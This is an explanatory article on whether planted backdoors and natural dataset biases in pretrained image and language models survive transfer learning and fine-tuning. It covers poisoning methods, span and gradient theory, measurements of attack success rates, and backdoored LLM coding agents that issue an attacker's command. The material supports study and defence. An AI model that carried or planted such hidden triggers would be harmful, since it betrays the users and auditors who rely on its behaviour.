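# Planted Backdoors and Natural Dataset Biases as Sources of Inherited Behaviour in Transfer Learning

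## What is the difference between a planted backdoor and a natural bias in a pretrained model?

Transfer learning adapts an already trained model to a new task. A company or laboratory trains a neural network on a large general dataset and publishes its weights, the millions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Other people download the weights and train them further on small datasets for their own tasks. The adapted model usually performs far better than one trained from scratch on the same small dataset, but it can also inherit faults from the original model. An attacker may have planted such a fault, or it may come from an ordinary correlation in the original training data.

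Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) give an example of each in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, both using ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. To plant a backdoor, they pasted a small yellow square onto some of the dog photographs and trained a classifier on the altered collection. The classifier makes errors when the same square appears in the corner of other pictures. To show a natural bias, they used a classifier trained on the unaltered photographs. When a round yellow shape is added to a picture of something else, this classifier shifts its predictions towards ImageNet's "tennis ball" class. Both responses can carry over when other people adapt the classifiers to new tasks.

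### Pretraining and adaptation

Training a network from scratch means starting with random weights and adjusting them until the outputs match the labels. This takes a lot of labelled data, and many tasks have little. Oxford 102 Flowers, one of the datasets that Salman and colleagues use, has 2,040 training photographs, 20 for each of 102 kinds of flower. Pretraining gets around the shortage by first training a network, called the source model, on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Classifying the flowers is then the target task, and the 2,040 photographs are the target dataset.

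Image networks work in layers. The early and middle layers turn an image into a list of feature values, which register such things as edges, colours and shapes, and the last layer combines those values into a score for each class. Because the target task has different classes, anyone who adapts the source model has to replace the last layer. What happens to the other layers depends on the mode of adaptation:

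- In **fixed-feature transfer**, the user puts in a new last layer with random weights and trains only that layer. Every other weight stays as the supplier delivered it.
- In **full-network fine-tuning**, the user also puts in a new last layer, but training can then change all the weights.

Intermediate options include retraining several layers and keeping the rest fixed. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) kept a traffic-sign detector's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the three layers after them. Results from different studies therefore do not always come from the same procedure.

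An inherited behaviour is a response in the adapted model that comes from the source model and not from the target dataset. A user can look through a target dataset of 2,040 flower photographs in an afternoon, but the source data may be huge, and the supplier may never have released it. The natural way to test for an inherited behaviour is to take two source models that differ in a known way, adapt both to the same target dataset by the same procedure, and compare the results over several random runs.

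### Triggers, backdoors and biases

A trigger is an input pattern that consistently changes a model's output. Security researchers often use a narrower definition that includes an attacker. Gu and colleagues define a trigger as a secret property that the attacker chooses, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise defines triggers as part of its account of poisoning attacks. The first definition does not specify how the model acquired the response, so it can be used to ask whether models that nobody attacked also have triggers.

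A planted backdoor is a response to a trigger, and someone deliberately builds that response into a model by altering its data, training or weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) lists two properties that the attacker wants: the trigger should work, and the model should perform about as well as before on inputs without it. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't expose a backdoor with the second property, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

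Attackers can plant a backdoor in several ways. The classic method is to paste a trigger onto some training images and change their labels to a class the attacker chooses. Salman and colleagues pasted yellow squares onto dog images but kept the correct labels, so the dataset contained an artificial association between yellow squares and dogs even though no image was mislabelled. A method called FLIP changes only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With 3% of the labels flipped, the trained network classified 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the class the attacker wanted. Searching those training images for a suspicious pattern would reveal nothing, because the images themselves are unchanged.

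A natural bias is a model's reliance on a feature that happened to occur with a label in unaltered training data. In this literature, "bias" can also mean the underrepresentation of a group. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) studies both spurious correlations and underrepresentation, and finds that fine-tuned models can inherit either. Spurious correlations are easier to compare with backdoors because one can add the correlated feature to an input and observe the effect.

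A natural bias can arise even when nothing is wrong with the data. Tennis balls are round and yellow, and a classifier that ignored this would be worse at recognising them. The fault is that the classifier gives these features too much weight when everything else in the picture indicates a different object.

A natural trigger is a pattern that works as a trigger on a model that nobody poisoned. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such patterns in models they downloaded from the internet. In one film-review sentiment classifier, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the predicted class on 90% of the test samples. Their definition requires a fixed transformation of the input that changes the class the model assigns but not the class a human would assign.

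Some natural triggers may not reflect a natural bias. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models for program code, separates natural backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns that an optimiser constructs to fool a model on many inputs. These patterns need not resemble anything in the training data. The distinction seems right in principle, but researchers usually find natural triggers with an optimiser too, so it can be hard to tell which of the two a search has found.

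### Origin, form and effect

Discussions of backdoors and biases tend to conflate the origin, form and effect of a model's response. Origin is whether anyone intended the response. Form is what triggers it, which may be a compact pattern in one part of the input or a diffuse attribute of the whole input, such as the gender of the person in a photograph. Effect is how the output changes.

How artificial a trigger looks doesn't define whether it is planted or natural. In image models, some planted triggers are subtle attributes and some natural ones look like artificial patches. Chen and colleagues' comparison associates planted backdoors with crafted tokens and dead code, and natural ones with ordinary identifiers. That may well describe the typical cases in code models.

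| | Compact pattern | Diffuse attribute or whole-image change |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone planted it** | A yellow square on dog photographs (Salman and colleagues) | A photo filter that gives the image a grey style (Tao and colleagues); a faint wave pattern over 951 of 1,024 pixels (Dey and Islam) |
| **Nobody planted it** | A round yellow shape, from tennis balls (Salman and colleagues) | Gender as a cue for age in photographs of faces (Salman and colleagues) |

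Many planted backdoors belong in the top right cell. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) class 11 of the 16 attacks they implemented in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, as having global triggers and five as having local ones. A compact trigger can also look natural. Khaddaj and colleagues planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats, leaving the labels correct, and the trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Natural biases can have compact triggers too. Tao and colleagues found a patch that works on an ordinary ImageNet model and covers 0.9% of the image, while the planted patch they compared it with, in a different, deliberately poisoned model, covers 4.6%.

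The bottom right cell needs a qualification, because a bias can be partly natural and partly arranged. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, contains disproportionately many older men and younger women. Salman and colleagues strengthened this imbalance by selecting photographs, without altering any, so that their biased source dataset had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. Their tennis-ball case involves no such selection, so it is a better example of a bias that nobody arranged.

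Both planted backdoors and natural biases vary in their effects. Many planted backdoors steer the model to one class, but Gu and colleagues also built one that makes the model assign a traffic sign with a sticker to a random wrong class, to ruin its accuracy. The gender bias pushes predictions towards "old" for men and "young" for women, so it does most harm to young men and old women. For old men, it pushes predictions towards the right answer.

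An attacker can also deliberately exploit a natural bias that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues consider an attacker who plays no part in training and needs only the finished clean model and a few sample inputs. Such an attacker can discover the tennis-ball response and exploit it.

### Measuring a response to a trigger

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), and papers define it differently. For a classifier $C$, a trigger $T$ and an input $x$ with correct label $y$, Salman and colleagues use

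$$\text{ASR}(C, T) = \Pr\left[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \;\middle|\; C(x) = y\,\right].$$

This is the probability that adding the trigger makes the model misclassify an input it had classified correctly, whichever wrong label it gives. The stricter measure counts only outputs of the attacker's chosen label. Wu and colleagues use the stricter measure across their benchmark, and Dey and Islam use a version of it restricted to images from one source class.

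The two definitions can give quite different numbers for the same model. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 test images right, none of the images shows a cat, and the attacker wants the answer "cat". With the trigger added, 20 of the 80 correct answers become wrong, and 12 of those 20 become "cat". Of the 20 images that were wrong to begin with, 3 become "cat". The ASR is 20/80, or 25%, on Salman and colleagues' definition, and (12 + 3)/100, or 15%, on the strict definition.

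Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly, which is 60% in this example. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and here they fall 25% short because the model assigned that share of triggered images to a wrong class other than the target.

The strict measure is the natural one if the concern is whether an attacker gets what they wanted, but after transfer learning the attacker's label may no longer exist. CIFAR-10 has no tennis ball class, so a model adapted to it cannot predict "tennis ball" no matter what is pasted onto the image. The model can still make errors, and those errors can still concentrate in one of its ten classes. The looser definition counts these errors, but it does not distinguish a model that the trigger steers to one class from a model that it merely confuses.

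Neither number means much without a baseline from a clean model given the same trigger, partly because the trigger also obstructs the image. When Gu and colleagues put yellow squares on traffic signs, the accuracy of their clean detector fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, and on speed-limit signs it fell from 88.3% to 72.6%. The backdoored detector's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%, a drop of about 85 points. Subtracting the clean detector's 8-point drop leaves about 77 points attributable to the backdoor.

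Ordinary confusion between similar classes is another reason, and it affects the strict measure too. Dey and Islam trained models on entirely correct labels, applied the trigger, and counted how often the models still assigned images to the target class. The rate was 0.1% from truck to deer and 6.1% from dog to cat. An ASR of 6% would therefore be no evidence of a backdoor from dog to cat, but from truck to deer it would be sixty times the clean rate.

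The right baseline for a planted trigger is a second source model trained on the same data without the trigger and adapted in the same way. A baseline for a natural bias is harder to build, because removing one correlation from the data can leave others. Salman and colleagues could build a balanced dataset for their face experiment, with 2,500 photographs in each combination of age and gender. In another experiment, they compared a source dataset in which people appear with dogs but never with cats to one containing no people. Even the model trained without people was slightly more likely to predict "dog" when people were in the picture, and they suspect that other objects in those images were responsible.

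The tennis ball experiment compared the adapted model with one trained from scratch on the target dataset. This comparison rules out the target dataset as the cause, which is enough to call the behaviour inherited. It is weaker evidence about which property of the source data caused the behaviour, because the two models differ in everything that pretraining contributed, not only in the effect of the tennis balls.

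### Does inheritance need an attacker?

Gu and colleagues worry about a malicious supplier who tampers with a model's weights and uploads them to an online repository, where a user downloads them. But if unaltered data can also produce a hidden fault, an honest supplier with a secure pipeline can still deliver a model with a working trigger. An auditor of pretrained weights then cannot rely only on checking who trained the model, who had access to the data, and whether anyone altered either, because these checks will not reveal the trigger.

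Inspecting the model itself has a related problem. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, warns that natural vulnerabilities in a clean model may lead a detector to report an attack that never took place. This raises the questions of whether a behaviour can survive adaptation without an attacker and, if it can, what an auditor can justifiably conclude from finding a working trigger.

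## Why does fine-tuning leave some learned behaviour in place?

Fine-tuning changes a model in response to its errors on the target dataset. An inherited behaviour that causes no errors there produces no training signal to remove it. Salman and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, which is simple enough to work out exactly what survives.

### The linear argument

A linear classifier multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results. This gives a score $w \cdot x$, and the classifier predicts label 1 if the score is positive and label 0 if it is negative. Training measures the error on an example with a loss function, computes the gradient (the change of weights that would raise the loss fastest), and takes a small step in the opposite direction. For the logistic loss, the gradient on example $i$ is

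$$\nabla \ell = \left(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\right) x_i,$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the score into a probability of label 1. The bracket is a single number, so the gradient is just a number times the input. Salman and colleagues describe training with squared loss but print this logistic gradient. The slip is harmless, because the squared loss $(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ has the gradient $2(w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, which is also a number times the input.

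Fine-tuning starts from the source weights $w_{src}$ and adds up many such steps. The total change is therefore a sum of multiples of the target inputs, and mathematicians call the set of all such sums the span of the inputs. Now take a direction $u$ that is orthogonal to every target input, meaning that $u \cdot x_i = 0$ for all of them. Each step changes $u \cdot w$ by a multiple of $u \cdot x_i$, which is zero, so

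$$u \cdot w_{final} = u \cdot w_{src}.$$

Adding $u$ to an input changes the score by $u \cdot w$, so the adapted model responds to $u$ exactly as strongly as the source model did, no matter how long training lasts.

Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the 2,040 photographs from Oxford 102 Flowers span at most 1.4% of the dimensions.

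Most real features lie partly inside the span and partly outside it. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, give a formula that covers this case. If training fits the target labels perfectly, the final weights are

$$w_{final} = P_{\perp} w_{src} + P_{\parallel} w_{target},$$

where $w_{target}$ are the weights that generate the correct target labels, $P_{\parallel}$ keeps the part of a vector inside the span, and $P_{\perp}$ keeps the part outside it. The model learns the target task inside the span and keeps the source model outside it. Its response to a feature that straddles the two is partly relearned and partly inherited.

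### A worked example

Suppose the source weights are (1, 2), and the second weight applies to the suspect feature. The target dataset has two examples, (1, 0) with label 0 and (−1, 0) with label 1. The source model gets both wrong. Both gradients are zero in the second coordinate, so training can only change the first weight, which it lowers. Say training stops at (−1, 2).

The input (1, 0) now scores −1, which is right. With the feature present, the input is (1, 1) and scores −1 + 2 = +1, which is wrong. A test set without the feature would show 100% accuracy.

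Suppose we add two examples in which the feature is present but doesn't predict the label: (1, 1) with label 0 and (−1, 1) with label 1. At the weights (−1, 2), the logistic gradient for the first is 0.73 × (1, 1), because the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.73. The gradient for the second is only −0.05 × (−1, 1), because the model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. The second coordinates of these gradients add up to about 0.68. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the second weight falls. With a learning rate of 1 (the number that scales each step), one step on all four examples changes the weights to (−2.32, 1.32), and the model then classifies all four correctly.

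| Input | Correct label | Score at source weights (1, 2) | Score after training on two examples (−1, 2) | Score after one step on all four (−2.32, 1.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1, wrong | −1, right | −2.32, right |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −1, wrong | 1, right | 2.32, right |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 3, wrong | 1, wrong | −1, right |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1, right | 3, right | 3.63, right |

Further training drives the second weight towards zero, because that is the only value at which its gradient on these four examples is zero. But this depends on the labels. If the target dataset had contained only (−1, 1) with label 1, fine-tuning would have increased the second weight and strengthened the inherited response.

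The example also shows that an unchanged weight doesn't guarantee an error. If training on the original two examples had continued until the first weight was below −2, the input (1, 1) would have scored below zero and been classified correctly. The feature would still have added 2 to every score, but that would no longer have been enough to change the answer.

### When the assumptions fail

**More examples than dimensions.** CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. They can span the whole input space, in which case fine-tuning can change the weights in every direction, but in some directions it does so very slowly. Suppose a feature is uncorrelated with the rest of the input, and its mean square across the target data is $\lambda$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent on squared loss closes a fraction $2\eta\lambda$ of the gap between the feature's weight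 and the weight that best fits the target data. After 1,000 steps with $\eta = 0.005$, almost none of the gap remains if $\lambda = 1$, but 99% of it remains if $\lambda = 0.001$.

The number of examples matters in a similar way. Shachaf and colleagues simulated inputs with 1,000 dimensions, of which 50 varied much more than the others. When the source and target tasks disagreed only along those 50, the fine-tuned model's error fell to zero with well under 1,000 examples. Disagreements along the other dimensions took more data to correct. If a feature is rare or faint in the target data, fine-tuning therefore corrects what the model learned about it little more than if the feature were absent.

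Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that the data leave alone. In principle this would erase an unused response, but the effect can be very slow. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier of dogs and cats with a learning rate of 0.005 and a decay of 0.00005, so each step multiplies an untouched weight by $1 - 0.00000025$. After 10,000 steps the weight would lose about 0.25% of its value, or roughly 2.5% with their momentum setting, which carries part of each step over into later ones. Their run took only about 100 steps (970 images in batches of 256, repeated 25 times).

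Weight decay is much weaker at the fine-tuning settings than at the start of pretraining. Pretraining on ImageNet used an initial learning rate of 0.5 and a decay of 0.0005. If that rate stayed constant, a weight changed only by decay, without momentum, would halve in about 2,800 steps. At the fine-tuning settings, it would take about 2.8 million.

The span argument assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam and similar methods rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the step is no longer a multiple of the input. Suppose the only target input is (1, 3). Plain gradient descent never changes the response in the orthogonal direction (3, −1), but an optimiser that equalises the coordinates does, because it steps along (1, 1). Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that such optimisers often reach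 drastically different solutions from plain gradient descent on simple problems with more parameters than data. However, this change is a side effect of the rescaling, and there is no reason to expect it to remove an unwanted response in particular.

### Deep networks

Stacking several linear layers changes the result, even though the stack still computes a single weighted sum. Shachaf and colleagues proved that depth rescales the inherited part in proportion to what the target task requires. If the target task in the worked example needed a first weight of −3, a single layer would end at (−3, 2), and the input (1, 1) would score −1, which is right. In the limit of a very deep stack, the weights would end at (−3, 6), and the same input would score +3. The proof assumes that pretraining began with weights near zero. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026)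 studies another simplified linear network and finds that the relative sizes of the weights in different layers also matter, so two source models that compute the same function can adapt differently.

Real transfer learning departs further from the linear argument because it replaces the last layer with random weights. A model with only one layer would then pass nothing on. A deep network keeps the features from its earlier layers, so a trigger can survive, but only if those layers still respond to it and the new last layer puts weight on the features it changes.

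The second condition is easy to meet by accident. If a source model has learned to treat a yellow square as evidence of a dog, the square probably raises some of the feature values that real dogs raise. A new last layer for telling pet breeds apart relies on those values, so the square affects its predictions even though no target image contained one. This would also explain why behaviour can carry over to CIFAR-10, where the span of the raw pixels doesn't shield any learned behaviour from fine-tuning.

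#### Why frozen features preserve more

Fixed-feature transfer guarantees the first condition because it freezes the earlier layers. The new last layer can only recombine the features it receives. If one feature mixes useful information with the trigger, the last layer cannot use that information without also using the trigger.

Shachaf and colleagues found an extreme case in a deep linear network, where pretraining from near-zero weights leaves the early layers with effectively one feature, the source model's score. If the user freezes those layers, the adapted model can only be a multiple of the source model, whatever the target data contain. With source weights (1, 2), the best available multiple in the worked example is (−1, −2). This gets (1, 0) and (−1, 0) right, but (−1, 1) scores −1 and is now wrong, because the second input feature now pushes inputs towards label 0 instead of label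 1. Adding the two extra examples doesn't help, because no multiple of (1, 2) gets all four inputs right. An ImageNet model has hundreds of features, so its last layer has much more freedom, but it still can't separate inputs that those features don't distinguish.

Full-network fine-tuning can change the features too. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-layer linear network and showed that training changes its features only along the span of the target inputs. The features of an input orthogonal to that span stay fixed, as in the one-layer case, but the last layer applied to them changes.

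They then checked how far this holds in a ResNet-50, a standard deep image network. They fine-tuned it to recognise animals such as bears, using some species for training and others for testing, and measured how far each image's features moved. The average distance was 0.0188 for the kinds of image in the target dataset and 0.0167 for the others. Features of the unfamiliar images moved less, as they predicted, but only by about 11%. The effect is guaranteed in the linear model but is only a slight tendency in the ResNet-50. The unfamiliar images were ordinary photographs of animals, so the experiment doesn't show how far the features of an image with an artificial trigger would move.

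The order of training may also matter. When Kumar and colleagues trained the last layer first and then the whole network, the features moved less than a tenth as far as in ordinary full fine-tuning. A trained last layer makes smaller errors than a random one, so the earlier layers receive smaller corrections. However, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that in a small non-linear network, the two-stage procedure damaged the pretrained features about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning did, while a method using different learning rates for different parts of the network hardly damaged them. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the features moved, whereas the later work measured how well a refitted last layer could still do the source task. It would be unwise to assume that two-stage training or ordinary full fine-tuning has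 a fixed effect on inherited behaviours.

Evidence from language models is consistent with the theory. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a backdoor designed to persist had an ASR of 67% after fine-tuning updated the full model, and survived completely when fine-tuning froze some of the parameters.

Freezing preserves useful behaviour for the same reason. Across ten test sets that differed from the target data, Kumar and colleagues found an average accuracy of 66.2% with frozen features and 59.3% after full fine-tuning. A user who chooses full fine-tuning to remove a backdoor may therefore also lose some of the source model's useful behaviour.

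#### Frozen weights are not quite frozen features

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a feature's average value and divides by its standard deviation. The network stores running estimates of both. Salman and colleagues froze the weights in their fixed-feature experiments but let these estimates keep updating on the target data, so the features could still change.

Suppose a trigger raises a feature by 4, and the feature's standard deviation is 2 on the source data and 1 on the target data. The trigger's normalised effect is 2 with the source statistics and 4 with the target statistics. If the feature varied more on the target data than on the source data, the effect would shrink. Updating the normalisation statistics can therefore amplify or weaken a response regardless of whether the response is useful. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and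 Provable Feature Learning* (2025) makes the related point that, in a linear transfer model, normalising the data can destroy the structure that the source and target tasks share.

### A first-order account

For deep networks, orthogonal inputs are less informative than orthogonal gradients. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, start from a backdoor loss $L_{bd}$, which is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen output a high probability on triggered inputs. Let $G_{bd}$ be the gradient of that loss, and $G_{cl}$ the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean target data. One benign training step changes the weights by $-\eta G_{cl}$, and to first order the backdoor loss becomes

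$$L_{bd}^{new} \approx L_{bd} - \eta\, G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}.$$

If the inner product $G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$ is positive, the step lowers the backdoor loss and so strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged.

The linear argument is a special case. In a linear model, both gradients are multiples of inputs, so orthogonal inputs give an inner product of zero. Suppose the triggered input in the worked example is the feature alone, (0, 1), and the attacker's chosen label is 1. At the weights (−1, 2), the inner product of the backdoor loss gradient and the gradient from the original two examples is zero. With the two extra examples, it is about −0.08, so fine-tuning raises the backdoor loss.

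The approximation covers one small step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a general version for how one training example affects the prediction for another, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate. The gradients change over thousands of steps. But *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned, so measurements at the start may remain informative.

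Zhan and colleagues tested this on language models that work as software-engineering agents, reading code and issuing commands. They compared variants of one backdoored model that differed in strength and gradient compatibility. Strength is high when the initial backdoor loss is low. Gradient compatibility is the inner product above divided by the length of $G_{bd}$. They measured ASR as the share of triggered inputs on which the model issues the attacker's exact command. With compatibility held close to zero, ASR after the same benign fine-tuning was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest. In two further comparisons at roughly constant strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

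These comparisons support the account but don't isolate causes, because the two properties depend on the same weights and the controls were approximate. They also used an earlier data split, in which some examples appeared in more than one part. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept an ASR of 40% on that split, compared with 20% on the stricter one, so the absolute levels may not hold on the stricter split.

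On the stricter division, they followed the ordinary backdoor through two stages of benign training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce recorded solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for the better attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | ASR before benign training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
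| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The reinforcement learning that followed was much gentler, with a peak learning rate one hundredth as high and 150 steps instead of 3,000, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning inherently preserves backdoors. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point, the 30-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from only 100 triggered inputs, so the rise could easily be noise.

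When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates on the same data, ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Starting near that point, 3,100 updates on new data reduced it to 2%, while fewer updates on the old data left it at 16%. This may be because, as in the linear model, repeating examples adds no new directions to their span, and the gradients shrink as the model fits them. But the new data consisted of failed attempts at tasks, whereas the old data consisted of successful ones, so novelty may not be the whole reason.

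### Intent does not enter the mechanism

These equations don't depend on why the source model learned a response. The second weight in the worked example could be 2 because an attacker pasted squares onto dog photographs or because real tennis balls are yellow, and fine-tuning would produce the same updates in both cases.

Intent can still affect survival indirectly. An attacker can choose a pattern that is unlikely to appear in ordinary target data, so fine-tuning is less likely to change the model's response to it. A natural bias relies on features of ordinary data, which the target dataset may well contain, and the dataset's labels may then weaken or reinforce the bias. If planted and natural behaviours of similar strength survive the same training procedure at different rates, the first explanation to check is how each feature relates to the target data.

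## Does a planted trigger survive adaptation to a new task?

A planted trigger often survives adaptation, at least in part. Researchers have measured attack success rates from 0% to 100% after fine-tuning on clean data. The rate depends on the target task, how the user adapts the model, and, probably most of all, whether the attacker designed the backdoor to persist. Simple backdoors usually weaken a great deal, and some disappear.

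### An early test on traffic signs

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested transfer with the traffic-sign detector whose backdoor makes it pick a random wrong class when a yellow square appears on a sign. They had trained this source model on 8,612 images of US stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To simulate an unsuspecting user adapting the model to recognise five classes of Swedish signs, they kept the convolutional layers and retrained the three layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish images. As a control, they adapted a clean US detector in the same way.

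| Source detector | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the yellow square | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |

Subtracting the control's drop leaves a drop of about 11 points attributable to the backdoor. The same subtraction for the US detectors gave about 77 points, so most of the effect disappeared in the move to Swedish signs, even though the user had frozen the convolutional layers. An accuracy test on clean signs would not have alerted the user to the backdoor, because the backdoored version scored slightly higher than the control.

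The averages hide large differences between classes. On mandatory signs, the square lowered accuracy by 22.3 points in the backdoored version and 4.8 in the control. On warning signs, it lowered accuracy by 22.6 points in the backdoored version but also by 17.3 in the control, so the backdoor accounts for only about 5 points of the drop. Gu and colleagues give no error bars, and a difference of that size in one class could be noise.

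They also tried to strengthen the backdoor before release. They had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US detector that became active only when the square was present. These neurons also responded to the square in the Swedish detector. Multiplying their input weights by 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the square and 68.3% on clean signs. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract is for this strengthened version and matches the gap between its 45.1% and the control's 70.2%. For the ordinary backdoor, that gap is 8.6 points.

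Strengthening beyond a factor of 50 added little to the square's effect. The square lowered accuracy by 28 points at a factor of 50 and by 29 at a factor of 100. Over the same range, accuracy on clean signs fell from 62.4% to 59.4%, so the extra strengthening mostly made the model worse overall.

### A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

The traffic-sign experiment covers one source task and one closely related target task, but Salman and colleagues tested a similar trigger on a much wider range of tasks. Their source dataset was the version of ImageNet with yellow squares on some correctly labelled dog photographs. Dogs make up 118 of the 1,000 classes, so altering 10% of the dog photographs changes about 1.2% of the dataset if the classes are similar in size. The square became evidence for dogs in general rather than for a single label chosen by the attacker.

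They trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, on the altered collection and another on clean ImageNet. They then adapted both to other image datasets, covering subjects such as food, aircraft, cars and pets, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. None of these training images contained the square. They repeated each experiment five times. Their ASR counts every new error that the square causes.

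With fixed-feature transfer, the square caused more errors in models from the backdoored source than in models from the clean source across the target datasets. Salman and colleagues plot the error rates as bars without printed values, so their results show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

Full-network fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. Both modes of adaptation used the same training settings, so the difference comes from freezing the layers, not from the learning rate or length of training. The comparison doesn't show how much of the effect would survive under settings chosen specifically for full fine-tuning.

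#### More triggered images did not mean more transfer

Salman and colleagues also varied how many dog photographs carried the square. Adding more triggered photographs raised the ASR in the source model but did not reliably raise it in the adapted models. Even a small fraction of triggered photographs was enough for the effect to transfer. In this experiment, at least, the source model's ASR did not predict the adapted model's ASR well.

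This seems to conflict with the traffic-sign result, where strengthening the backdoor increased the damage after transfer, and with Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors in software-engineering agents survived fine-tuning better. The results may differ because the experiments strengthened different parts of the model. Gu and colleagues amplified neurons in layers that the user keeps. Adding the square to more dog photographs may mainly teach the ImageNet model's last layer to rely on the square, and the user discards that layer. Salman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

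#### ResNet-18 was the most susceptible network

An appendix reports the same basic experiment on several other standard image networks, with CIFAR-10 as the target. The backdoor carried over in all of them with fixed-feature transfer, but every architecture except ResNet-18 seemed more resistant with full-network fine-tuning.

All the experiments in the body of the paper use ResNet-18, so its main claim, that planted triggers survive full fine-tuning, is based on the network in which they survive best. The appendix covers only one target dataset, CIFAR-10, which has more training images than most of the other targets. A smaller dataset might have left more of the backdoor in place in the other networks too.

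### One backdoor, nine language tasks

The effect of the target task is clearer in language models, because researchers have published the numbers. In *Patronus*, a paper on detecting backdoors in pretrained language models, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in BERT, a model commonly fine-tuned to classify text. They then fine-tuned it on clean data for nine tasks.

The attacker in this setting doesn't know which labels the user will choose, so the backdoors link trigger words to a fixed internal representation rather than to a label. Zhao and colleagues used three versions, called NeuBA, POR-1 and POR-2. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each after fine-tuning, and the rate for a BERT model that never had a backdoor.

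| Target task | Clean model | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, positive or negative) | 8.0% | 75.9% | 100% | 99.6% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews, positive or negative) | 9.3% | 11.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 30.9% | 87.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Twitter (toxic posts) | 7.4% | 26.9% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Enron (spam email) | 0.4% | 31.5% | 58.6% | 35.4% |
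| Ling-Spam (spam email) | 4.1% | 40.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (sentences from film reviews, five ratings) | 25.3% | 74.5% | 100% | 100% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 5.6% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 91.4% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 12.1% | 23.8% | 80.1% | 95.4% |

NeuBA's results vary most. Its ASR is 68 points above the clean model's on SST-2 but only 2 points above it on IMDB. Both tasks involve classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so a similar subject and the same labels do not guarantee similar survival. IMDB inputs are whole reviews rather than sentences, and a few trigger words might have less influence in a longer text. But long inputs alone can't be enough to defeat a backdoor, because both POR backdoors kept an ASR above 99% on IMDB.

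At least one of the three backdoors survived fine-tuning on every task. Fine-tuning on IMDB nearly eliminated NeuBA but left the other two intact. Fine-tuning on Enron reduced POR-2's rate to 35%, still about 90 times the clean model's rate. A user who fine-tuned on IMDB and found that the model didn't respond to NeuBA's triggers would have learned little about how the same source model would behave on OLID.

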